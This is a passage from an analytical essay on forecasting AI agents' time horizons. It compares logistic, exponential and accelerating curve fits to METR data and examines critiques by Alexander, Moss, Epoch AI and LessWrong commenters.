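| Two-part model, flexible spline | 511.80 | 22.6 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,874.67 | 53.6 minutes |

The logistic curve's error is less than a twelfth of the exponential's, but Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same data they used for the fit, so the table can't show which curve predicts new models better. They acknowledge this and explain that they had too few models to hold any back. The logistic curve's typical miss of 5 minutes is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the horizons themselves. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from about half an hour to 1.8 hours. A curve that passes this close to such uncertain points may be fitting their errors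 as well as the trend.

### Minutes or log minutes

The comparison also depends on the unit of error. METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the logistic curve minimises squared errors in minutes. The table gives both curves' errors in minutes, the unit used to fit the logistic curve.

Squared error in minutes gives most of the weight to the latest models. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max is about 32 minutes and adds roughly 1,050 to the sum of squares, while a 20% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5 minutes on METR's original suite, adds only 1. In log minutes, the two misses count equally because both predictions are off by the same factor.

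A curve fitted to horizons measured in minutes can therefore be very wrong about the early years with almost no effect on the overall fit. The refitted logistic curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds and GPT-2 a horizon of about a seventh of a millisecond. METR's estimate for GPT-2 is about two seconds, which is more than 10,000 times the curve's value, but the difference is only about 0.03 minutes.

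The exponential has the opposite problem, because a small proportional error is a large error in minutes when the horizon is long. Its total squared error across the 15 models is about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would produce. If we fit the exponential to minimise errors in minutes, as the logistic curve was, its average squared error falls from 340 to about 90. That is still about three times the logistic curve's error, but the gap is around four-fifths smaller. Most of the logistic curve's apparent advantage therefore came from how each curve was fitted, and the rest came from its shape.

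The logistic curve keeps some advantage because progress did slow for part of 2025. From o3 in April to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November, the longest horizon grew by a factor of 1.8, a doubling time of almost nine months. But the slowdown disappears if the period starts slightly earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. From then to November, the horizon grew from 59 minutes to 162, doubling about every 184 days, slightly faster than the long-run figure of 207. An analyst working in log minutes would see no bend over this longer period and would put the inflection point far in the future or find none at all. This probably explains how two groups could fit the same type of curve to largely the same models and reach opposite conclusions.

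The measurement errors favour fitting the curve to the logarithm of the horizon rather than to minutes. METR's intervals are roughly proportional to the horizons, so GPT-5's estimate could be off by hours and GPT-4's only by minutes. Minimising squared error in minutes therefore makes the curve match the least certain estimates most closely. Still, neither unit is simply correct, and someone who cares only about next year's agents has some reason to give recent models more weight, which fitting in minutes does.

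### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

Ge and colleagues add a causal story to their simple curve because they accept that the data can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. In their account, bigger models and more training data drove the early growth, until scaling became too expensive. Developers then began to train models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Reasoning became a second source of growth just as the first was fading, and the two together looked like one unbroken exponential.

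Their model multiplies the two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are scaling factors. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. Multiplication is meant to reflect the idea that reasoning strengthens a good base model but can't replace one. In the preferred version, $b$ and $r$ are both logistic curves.

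In this model, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The paper's two fits give different forecasts for mid-2026. At METR's long-run pace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon would grow to about 5 hours by July 2026. The two-part model stays close to that trend until then, but the simple logistic curve can never rise above about 3.4 hours. Both curves eventually flatten, which is enough to support the paper's argument that a plateau is plausible.

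The data also do little to separate base ability from reasoning. The last frontier model in the list that clearly lacks reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimated inflection point for base ability comes a month later, so the supposed plateau in base models falls in a period when the list contains almost no base models. The fit therefore has to estimate base ability in that period from the total ability of reasoning models. The inflection point for reasoning is more than six months after the last data point, so its estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements.

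The error table also calls for caution because one of its results is surprising. The exponential version of the two-part model reduces to a plain exponential as the contribution of reasoning shrinks to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's line, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Part of the reason must be how the model was estimated. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, with mild assumptions about the likely parameter values, and then measured the models' error in minutes. They say such comparisons are not fair.

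### What the theorem proves

The paper also contains a theorem about growth driven by several technologies. It considers the product of $n$ logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the gap between inflection points. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for three periods. Early on, the product grows exponentially, like $e^{nx}$. Between the first and last inflection points it behaves roughly like

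$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(n - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

which still rises quickly but at a falling relative rate. After the last inflection point it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

This is because each technology adds the same amount to the relative growth rate until it reaches its inflection point, and then stops contributing. With three technologies, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to six months when the first stops contributing and to twelve when the second does, and growth would end when the third does.

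This result shows that progress plateaus if it comes from a finite list of saturating technologies, but it can't show that the list is finite or that reasoning is the last item on it. Ge and colleagues write that the plateau is built into their model unless another breakthrough arrives, and that only knowledge of the field can settle how likely one is. They also acknowledge that their assumption that abilities multiply is unproven, and that their two components leave out much of what developers do, such as improving training data.

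The theorem also doesn't fit METR's data well. The relative growth rate of the product above can only fall, but on METR's original suite the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 109 days for those since 2024. Growth can speed up only if a new technology enters partway through. The two-part model allows this by switching reasoning on with the first reasoning models, but the theorem leaves out that step, which the next forecast depends on.

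### What the next models did

A measurement that contradicted the simple curve was available before the paper came out. METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave it as 4 hours 50 minutes in early January. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February, but their data end with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5.

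The Opus 4.5 estimate alone couldn't have refuted the curve. Its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, and the lower end is well below the implied ceiling of 205 minutes. But it would have changed the fit. The two November models average about 226 minutes, above that ceiling. If we add Opus 4.5 to the data and refit in minutes, a 10-hour ceiling and no ceiling fit almost equally well, and the inflection point in June 2025 disappears.

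The next table compares three forecasts with METR's estimates, in hours. The logistic column uses the refitted curve, which has a ceiling of 205 minutes. The other two forecasts are exponentials that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025. One doubles every 207 days, METR's long-run figure, and the other every 104 days, the pace Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024.

| Model | Logistic curve | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 104 days | METR's estimate |
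|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 10 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 15 | at least 16 |

The logistic curve was too low by a factor of about four for Opus 4.6 and at least five for Mythos Preview. The long-run exponential did almost as badly, because the two curves had barely separated by then. Only the faster exponential came close. The outcome is therefore strong evidence against a ceiling of three and a half hours, but it does not vindicate the seven-month doubling time that the paper set out to criticise.

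The comparison with the logistic ceiling isn't entirely fair, because METR had changed its tasks. The first estimate in the table comes from the original suite and the other two from the enlarged one, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.3 hours, which is also the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. On its own, Opus 4.6 is therefore weaker evidence against the ceiling than its 12-hour figure suggests. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, since its interval starts at 8.5 hours.

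By November 2026, the gap was too large for any of these corrections to matter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is almost 12 times the ceiling of 205 minutes. The article gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months.

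The two-part model is harder to judge. It predicted that horizons would follow METR's line until July 2026, but measured horizons were already far above that line by February. Its forecast of a plateau after July also looks wrong if horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months. Its supporters could answer that there was a new breakthrough, which the model permits at any time. That would preserve the model's causal explanation but make it nearly impossible to test with horizon data.

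Forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious in early 2026, though by much less. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which soon looked too low. Cotra had given about a one-in-five chance that it would still be below 15 hours by then. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in May.

### The dispute over premature ceilings

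The sharpest criticism of the paper came from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but objects to the assumption that the bend must come just when somebody fits the curve. He ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and reproduces a chart on which the next model released lies far above the fitted curve.

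The other two entries are official forecasts. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to flatten, but it continued at the same rate. The forecasters were right that neither trend could last forever, but they repeatedly predicted the slowdown too early.

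These examples show that the mistake is easy to make, but not how common it is, because Alexander picked them for being wrong. His post also includes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. It then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe a very similar process, in which reasoning models correspond to the latest generation of engine.

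Alexander's more useful point is that a ceiling can improve a forecast if it comes from something other than the curve, because it then adds information that the early data lack. For example, an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet from physics, and an epidemiologist can estimate how many people are susceptible to a disease. A ceiling estimated from the curve alone adds no information, and in that case he recommends assuming by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Ge and colleagues offer a cause for the slowdown, but they don't derive a limit from it. They estimate how much reasoning can contribute from the curve itself, with no independent estimate, such as one based on the cost of training.

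The paper calls continued exponential improvement plausible and presents its analysis as an alternative, not a rebuttal, meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. Its stated goal was to estimate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately. But placing the inflection point in the past is itself a forecast, because it implies that the horizon will never double again. The paper's conclusion is also firmer than these caveats, since it describes the growth in capabilities as "plateauing or possibly linear".

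The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The original title was a question with a "competing hypothesis" attached. The conference version is a position paper, a category for arguments about the direction of the field. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them.

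One such evaluation, suggested in the first version, was to wait for more data and see which curve had predicted it best. The simple logistic curve had already failed that test by the time METR published its estimate for Mythos Preview in May 2026.

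## Which growth curve do the data favour?

The failure of one logistic fit doesn't show which curve to use instead. In early 2026, two analyses compared several curves on overlapping data and reached different conclusions. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found that four growth trends, one of them with a ceiling, fit METR's results about equally well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, a single straight line predicted later models worse than curves that allow progress to speed up.

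### Ability and difficulty on one scale

METR first estimates a time horizon for each agent and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss did both at once, using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students on questions of unequal difficulty. Each agent gets an ability $\theta$. Each task gets a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The chance of success is

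$$p = \sigma\big(a\,(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic curve. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The next step ties difficulty to the time $t$ that a person needs:

$$b = c + \kappa \ln t + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ and $\kappa$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard for an agent as a typical task 4.7 times as long, so a difficult ten-minute task can be as hard as a typical 47-minute one.

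Finally, ability follows a trend over release dates, though each agent may lie somewhat above or below it. Moss estimated all these quantities together using Bayesian methods, which start with a prior (a range of plausible values for each unknown) and update it with the data. This gives a range of possible trends and a 95% credible interval for any date read off them.

Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. Moss tried this linear trend and three others. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with credible intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which uses it to predict when AI could automate coding.

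| Trend in ability | Time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Grows exponentially | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Doubles faster and faster | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
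| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three trends reach the one-month threshold within ten months of each other, but they reach the 125-year threshold up to 31 months apart. The second threshold is 10.6 doublings above the first. The linear trend takes 46 months to get from one to the other, or 4.4 months per doubling, while the quadratic trend takes 25 months, or 2.4 months per doubling.

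Moss seems to count all of the roughly 730 hours in a month. If a month meant 167 working hours, the linear trend, which doubles every 4.3 months, would imply a horizon of under an hour in December 2025, far below METR's estimates for the best agents. Switching to working hours would make both linear dates about nine months earlier.

### Why the four trends tied

Moss compared the four trends using cross-validation, leaving out one result at a time. Each trend's score was the sum of the log probabilities that the fitted model gave to the left-out results. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error was 0.067 for every trend.

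This test can barely distinguish the trends. For example, if GPT-5.2's attempt at one task is left out, its other results are enough to estimate its ability, whichever trend Moss assumes. The trend matters much more for an agent with no results, such as any future model. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the four trends are equally plausible, although it does confirm that Moss's results can't be used to choose between them.

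Two other findings support the same conclusion. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the prior for that date. The power law was slightly more informative. It could bend either way, and the estimate bent upwards, so the data did not support slowing within that family of curves.

The "almost never" result for the saturating trend mostly reflects an assumption about the ceiling and shouldn't count as a finding that agents will stall before reaching one month. As with the logistic fits to time horizons, the data cannot exclude a very high ceiling, and a saturating trend with one would reach one month at about the same time as the linear trend. The priors must therefore be the main reason such ceilings are nearly absent from Moss's results. Moss had AI coding tools choose the priors and did not check how much the results depended on them.

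All the dates also depend on task difficulty rising linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. *BRIDGE* (2026), another item response analysis, found the same relationship across several benchmarks and a doubling time of about six months. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes depart from the line, and reaching a month (730 hours) means extending it to 24 times the length of METR's longest tasks.

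Moss warns that the credible intervals are too narrow because the model treats each task's human time as exact. Repeated attempts at the same task can also make the intervals too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either always succeeded or always failed at a task. METR's type of model, which treats the attempts as independent, would predict about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

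### METR's replies

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss's post that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that the linear trend and a power law that speeds up slightly would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. This doesn't refute Kwa's guess, because the score changes so little with the choice of trend. With the older models included, the data bend visibly around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and a single smooth curve fits that bend poorly. Moss preferred to leave the older models out for forecasting.

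Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted the broken line that Moss had skipped to save computing time. The break came in early 2024, and ability rose almost eight times as fast after it. Korenblit also blended the broken and unbroken lines, with weights chosen to best predict left-out results, and the broken line received 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win".

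In the other exchange, Moss accused METR of overstating the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. Moss distinguished two meanings of an 80% success rate. In the "typical" sense, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. In the "marginal" sense, it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of a given length.

An example shows why the two meanings differ. Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty, a third are easier by 2 units of log-odds and a third are harder by the same amount. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the average tasks succeeds on 97% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 71% overall. It reaches 80% overall only on shorter tasks. At 50%, the agent's higher success rate on easy tasks offsets its lower rate on hard ones, so the two meanings agree.

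Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes in the typical sense and 5 minutes in the marginal sense for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss had assumed that METR measured the horizon in the typical sense. Kwa replied that METR's measure was closer to the marginal sense, because METR fits its curve to every task of a given length without calculating an average difficulty. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matched either sense.

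Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal version is the right one to measure. But Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents, the opposite of Moss's correction. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the task lengths for real differences in difficulty, and recalled that only about 60% of researchers' estimates of task length came within a factor of three of the measured time. Such errors could explain the very low 5-minute figure, and the claim of a tenfold overstatement looks weak.

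The dispute affects forecasts less than the gap between 5 and 110 minutes might suggest. Under the linear trend, switching from the typical to the marginal version delays a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the quadratic trend, it delays that horizon from February 2028 to January 2029. The switch lowers the whole curve without changing how fast it rises, so it has almost no bearing on whether progress is slowing.

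### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A flexible curve can fit the errors in known data along with the trend. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, have horizons 0, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1 doublings above the first model's. The best straight line misses each point by at most 0.15 doublings, while a cubic curve passes exactly through all four. If a fifth model, released one interval later, reaches 4 doublings, the line's prediction of 4.05 is almost perfect. The cubic predicts 5.8, a horizon about 3.5 times too long.

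Data collected after a curve was fitted are a good test of its shape, because the curve couldn't have been adjusted to match them. METR's original exponential had an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The logistic curve of Ge and colleagues fitted the same models' horizons even more closely when they measured errors in minutes. But both curves gave horizons that were far too low for the agents of early 2026.

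Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report a less extreme case in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. A straight line fitted to the leading scores up to September 2024 slightly underpredicted the leading scores over the following year. They deliberately chose a cutoff that made prediction difficult, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every model that later set a record on their score was a reasoning model.

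To test a growth curve, the analyst has to hold back the later agents' results. METR held back families of tasks when it compared success curves in March 2026, and Moss held back single results. Both were testing whether a model can predict how an agent already in the data will do on another task.

### Epoch AI's test on later models

Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability. The first was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The second was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. The third was an index of mathematics tests, ranging from competition to research level. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools.

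An index that combines benchmarks can keep rising after its easier tests saturate. It can also predict other measures better than a single test does. Ho and colleagues used some models to fit a conversion from their capability score to METR's time horizons, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores were less accurate than guessing the average horizon.

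Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ as the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A different level and pace for reasoning models |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Line with logarithm | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$, $c \ge 0$ | Very gradual acceleration |
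| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$, $c \ge 0$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, $p > 1$ | Acceleration set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$, $c > 0$ | Acceleration in proportion to the pace |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite value at $t_0$ |

These formulas apply to the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a single line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

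The test imitates a forecaster who updates as models come out. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and predicted everything after that. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again, until the series ended. Epoch AI measured the errors on the next model and at several distances up to a year ahead, but it decided beforehand to use six months ahead as its main standard so that it couldn't pick whichever distance favoured a particular curve.

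### Four ways to choose the data

Release schedules can distort a growth curve, so Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways. The first version includes only frontier models. The second includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants. These two versions contain one point per model.

The other two versions contain one point per day. In the third, each point is the best score so far, so the curve stays flat between records and jumps at each new one. This can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose the score developers could achieve rises by one point a month. The best available model is then on average three points behind what developers could build if records come every six months, but only half a point behind if they come every month. Switching to monthly records therefore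 adds an average of 2.5 points to the curve even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. In the fourth version, Epoch AI avoided this by drawing a straight line between successive records.

Epoch AI then checked whether its rankings depended on a few observations. For each measure and each version of the data, it found the curve with the lowest average error when forecasting six months ahead. It then dropped one model at a time, or one block containing a tenth of the days, and compared the curves again. It included any curve that beat the original best curve in at least 5% of these trials in the set of best-performing curves.

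The check guards against cases like METR's merge-rate data, where one early model's leverage largely determined which curve won. It is also quite lenient towards the runners-up, since in a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve joins the set if leaving out a single model makes it the winner. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test, but it is a useful caution against declaring one winner based on a small difference.

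### Faster on three measures out of four

From 2023 onwards, the time horizon, the capabilities index and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight-line trend. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

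Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It remains unclear whether the pace changed once and then stayed constant, as in the reasoning split, or increases every year, as in a quadratic or hyperbolic curve.

The success of the reasoning split is also weaker evidence than a successful advance forecast would be, because Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had changed the field. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them. The evidence for acceleration in general is stronger, because quadratic and power-law curves also did well, and a forecaster could have proposed those at any time.

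The split also doesn't prove that reasoning caused the change. Epoch AI points out that in the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more computing power for each answer. Reasoning models could still explain Korenblit's break in early 2024, even though they came later, because the segments of a broken line have to meet, and this can make the fit place a sudden jump too early. Suppose ability rises by 1 unit a year, jumps by 1 unit in September 2024 and then rises by 2.5 units a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in January 2024.

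WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on writing code in so few attempts without tools. If so, the faster progress elsewhere may partly reflect training for how coding agents normally work. However, WeirdML V2 is weak evidence of a constant pace because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Its first forecasts start from January 2025, when such models already existed, so none of them tested whether a single line could predict results across the change.

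The three measures that show acceleration aren't independent evidence for it either. They cover many of the same models and rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use the tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Putting the two results together

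The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because both are consistent with exponential growth in time horizons that became faster during 2024. Moss's main data set begins roughly when growth sped up, so a straight line only has to fit the faster period. Epoch AI's single line had to fit the slower period too, and did worse.

Neither analysis found signs of slowing up to early 2026. Epoch AI's broken line and reasoning split could have shown a slower pace in the later period, and Moss's power law could have bent downwards. This is fairly strong evidence that the time horizon had not grown more slowly since 2024 than before, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace kept increasing after that one change in pace.

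Later evidence suggests that progress may have accelerated. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, even a steep straight line for reasoning models would underestimate recent progress. But the estimate concerns one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

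Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an analyst could notice such a change by simulating benchmark scores for models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled. Their method detected the change about three months after it began. Real changes would probably take longer to confirm, because the simulated scores followed the same equations that the method assumes.

A ceiling would be harder to detect than a change of pace. None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's study levels off, so the study could not have detected a ceiling even if the data contained strong evidence of one. Adding a curve that does level off would help only if agents were already close to the ceiling.

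## How much can one model release change the trend?

A single release barely changes the estimated doubling time of METR's horizons when the estimate covers two years or more, but it can change an estimate covering less than a year by months. In METR's January 2026 figures for its original tasks, the longest horizon doubled about every eight months from OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max that November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and measuring from o3 to that model instead gives a doubling time of four and a half months.

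### Refitting the line with one model missing

We refit METR's straight line to the 12 models that set a record on its enlarged suite between May 2024 and February 2026, from GPT-4o (6 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours). Each row of the table starts the series at a later model.

| First model in the series | All models | Without the newest | Without the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 101 days | 102 days | 104 days |
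| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 117 days | 130 days | 132 days |
| o3, April 2025 | 132 days | 166 days | 110 days |

Removing Opus 4.6 makes almost no difference in the first row, although many people saw that release as a break in the trend. The last row has only six models, and removing one from either end gives estimates from 3.6 to 5.5 months.

The series leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR could only give a minimum of 16 hours. Adding it at that minimum would shorten the 117 days to 112. METR published most of the older estimates before its March correction, but the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 after it. Using the uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would also give 112 days.

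The difference between the rows follows from how a line is fitted. If one model's horizon is off by $\delta$ doublings, the slope of the line, in doublings per day, changes by

$$\Delta b = \delta\,\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2} \approx \frac{6\,\delta}{nT}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's release date and $\bar{x}$ is the average date. The approximation on the right is for the first or last of $n$ evenly spaced models over a period of $T$ days (for the first model, the sign is reversed). Halving the period usually halves the number of models too, so an error in the last model matters four times as much. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 24 hours instead of 12, the doubling time since May 2024 would fall from 101 days to 95, and the one since February 2025 from 117 to 100. Someone who simply compared Opus 4.6 with o3 would see it fall from 115 days to 83.

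METR's own fits are similarly stable over long periods. METR added Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and several other models after its January 2026 fits, but the doubling times barely changed. Poleg's *Old/New* reports about 188 days for all models and 129 days for those since 2023, compared with 196 and 131 in January. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) also gives 129 days since 2023.

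### The choice of start date

Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 changes the trend far more than removing any one model. In METR's January fits, it cuts the doubling time from about seven months to about three. Time horizons grew slowly between GPT-2 and GPT-4o, so fitting one line to both early and later models makes the estimated doubling time longer.

Starting the fit later is reasonable if the pace changed, but estimates of when it did differ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in October 2024 for METR's time horizons, with growth 40% faster afterwards, and in April 2024 for Epoch AI's own capabilities index, with growth 90% faster. A fit that begins in January 2024 therefore includes between three and nine months of the slower period.

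The very fast growth of 2024 may also overstate how quickly agents improved. From GPT-4o in May to o1 in December, the horizon rose from 6 to 38 minutes, doubling every 77 days. Most of that increase was within the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for agents. A trend line that starts in 2024 counts those easy doublings the same as any others, which could explain why the series that starts in February 2025 seems slower. The apparent slowdown between the first two rows of the table is therefore poor evidence that agents' underlying ability grew more slowly in 2025.

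### GPT-5 and the case for a return to seven months

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported horizons of around 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024. The next major test of that pace was GPT-5, released on 7 August. METR had first reported o3's horizon as 92 minutes. Doubling every four months would have raised that to about 175 minutes by GPT-5's release, while doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 133. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes.

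Many readers took this as a sign that the faster trend had failed. Commenting on tdo's LessWrong post of the result, β-redex compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which horizons grow faster and faster. The scenario's chart had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. β-redex expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and couldn't see another model closing the gap in time. Another commenter added that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, ten points below the scenario's figure for that month.

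In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress in 2025 was still faster than before, but the data also seemed consistent with a single jump at o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that very large training runs would bring the horizon to eight hours by then. When that didn't happen, Greenblatt lowered the chance of AI fully automating its own research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted doublings every 170 days for the next two years.

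One model's result could hardly have shown which forecast was right. The two forecasts for GPT-5, 133 and 175 minutes, are only 0.4 doublings apart, while METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 68 to 281 minutes, about one doubling either way. At the growth rates behind them, the forecasts take more than nine months to differ by a full doubling.

The estimate also changed. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that GPT-5 could have reached a horizon of 161 minutes without what looked like spurious failures, which would have meant a doubling every 140 days since o3 instead of every 197. METR later enlarged its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon more than o3's. With the new tasks, the horizon doubled every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5, close to the pace that GPT-5's earlier result had supposedly disproved.

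### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reversal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to strengthen the case that progress was slowing in the autumn of 2025. Its first published horizon was 113 minutes, below GPT-5's. Cole Wyeth, a LessWrong user who had predicted that exponential growth would soon turn into a sigmoid, wrote in tdo's thread that the "faster exponential" some people expected had not held up. Wyeth added that this conclusion rested on only one data point and might be proved wrong very soon.

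StanislavKrym replied that Wyeth was comparing one company's models with another's, and that the right comparison for Sonnet 4.5 was Claude Sonnet 4, which had reached 68 minutes four months earlier. That comparison gives a doubling time of 177 days. Using Claude Opus 4, at 80 minutes, gives 261 days, and using o3 gives a year and a half. Only the first figure compares Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier model of the same size and maker. StanislavKrym also wondered whether Anthropic had a stronger Opus model that it hadn't yet released.

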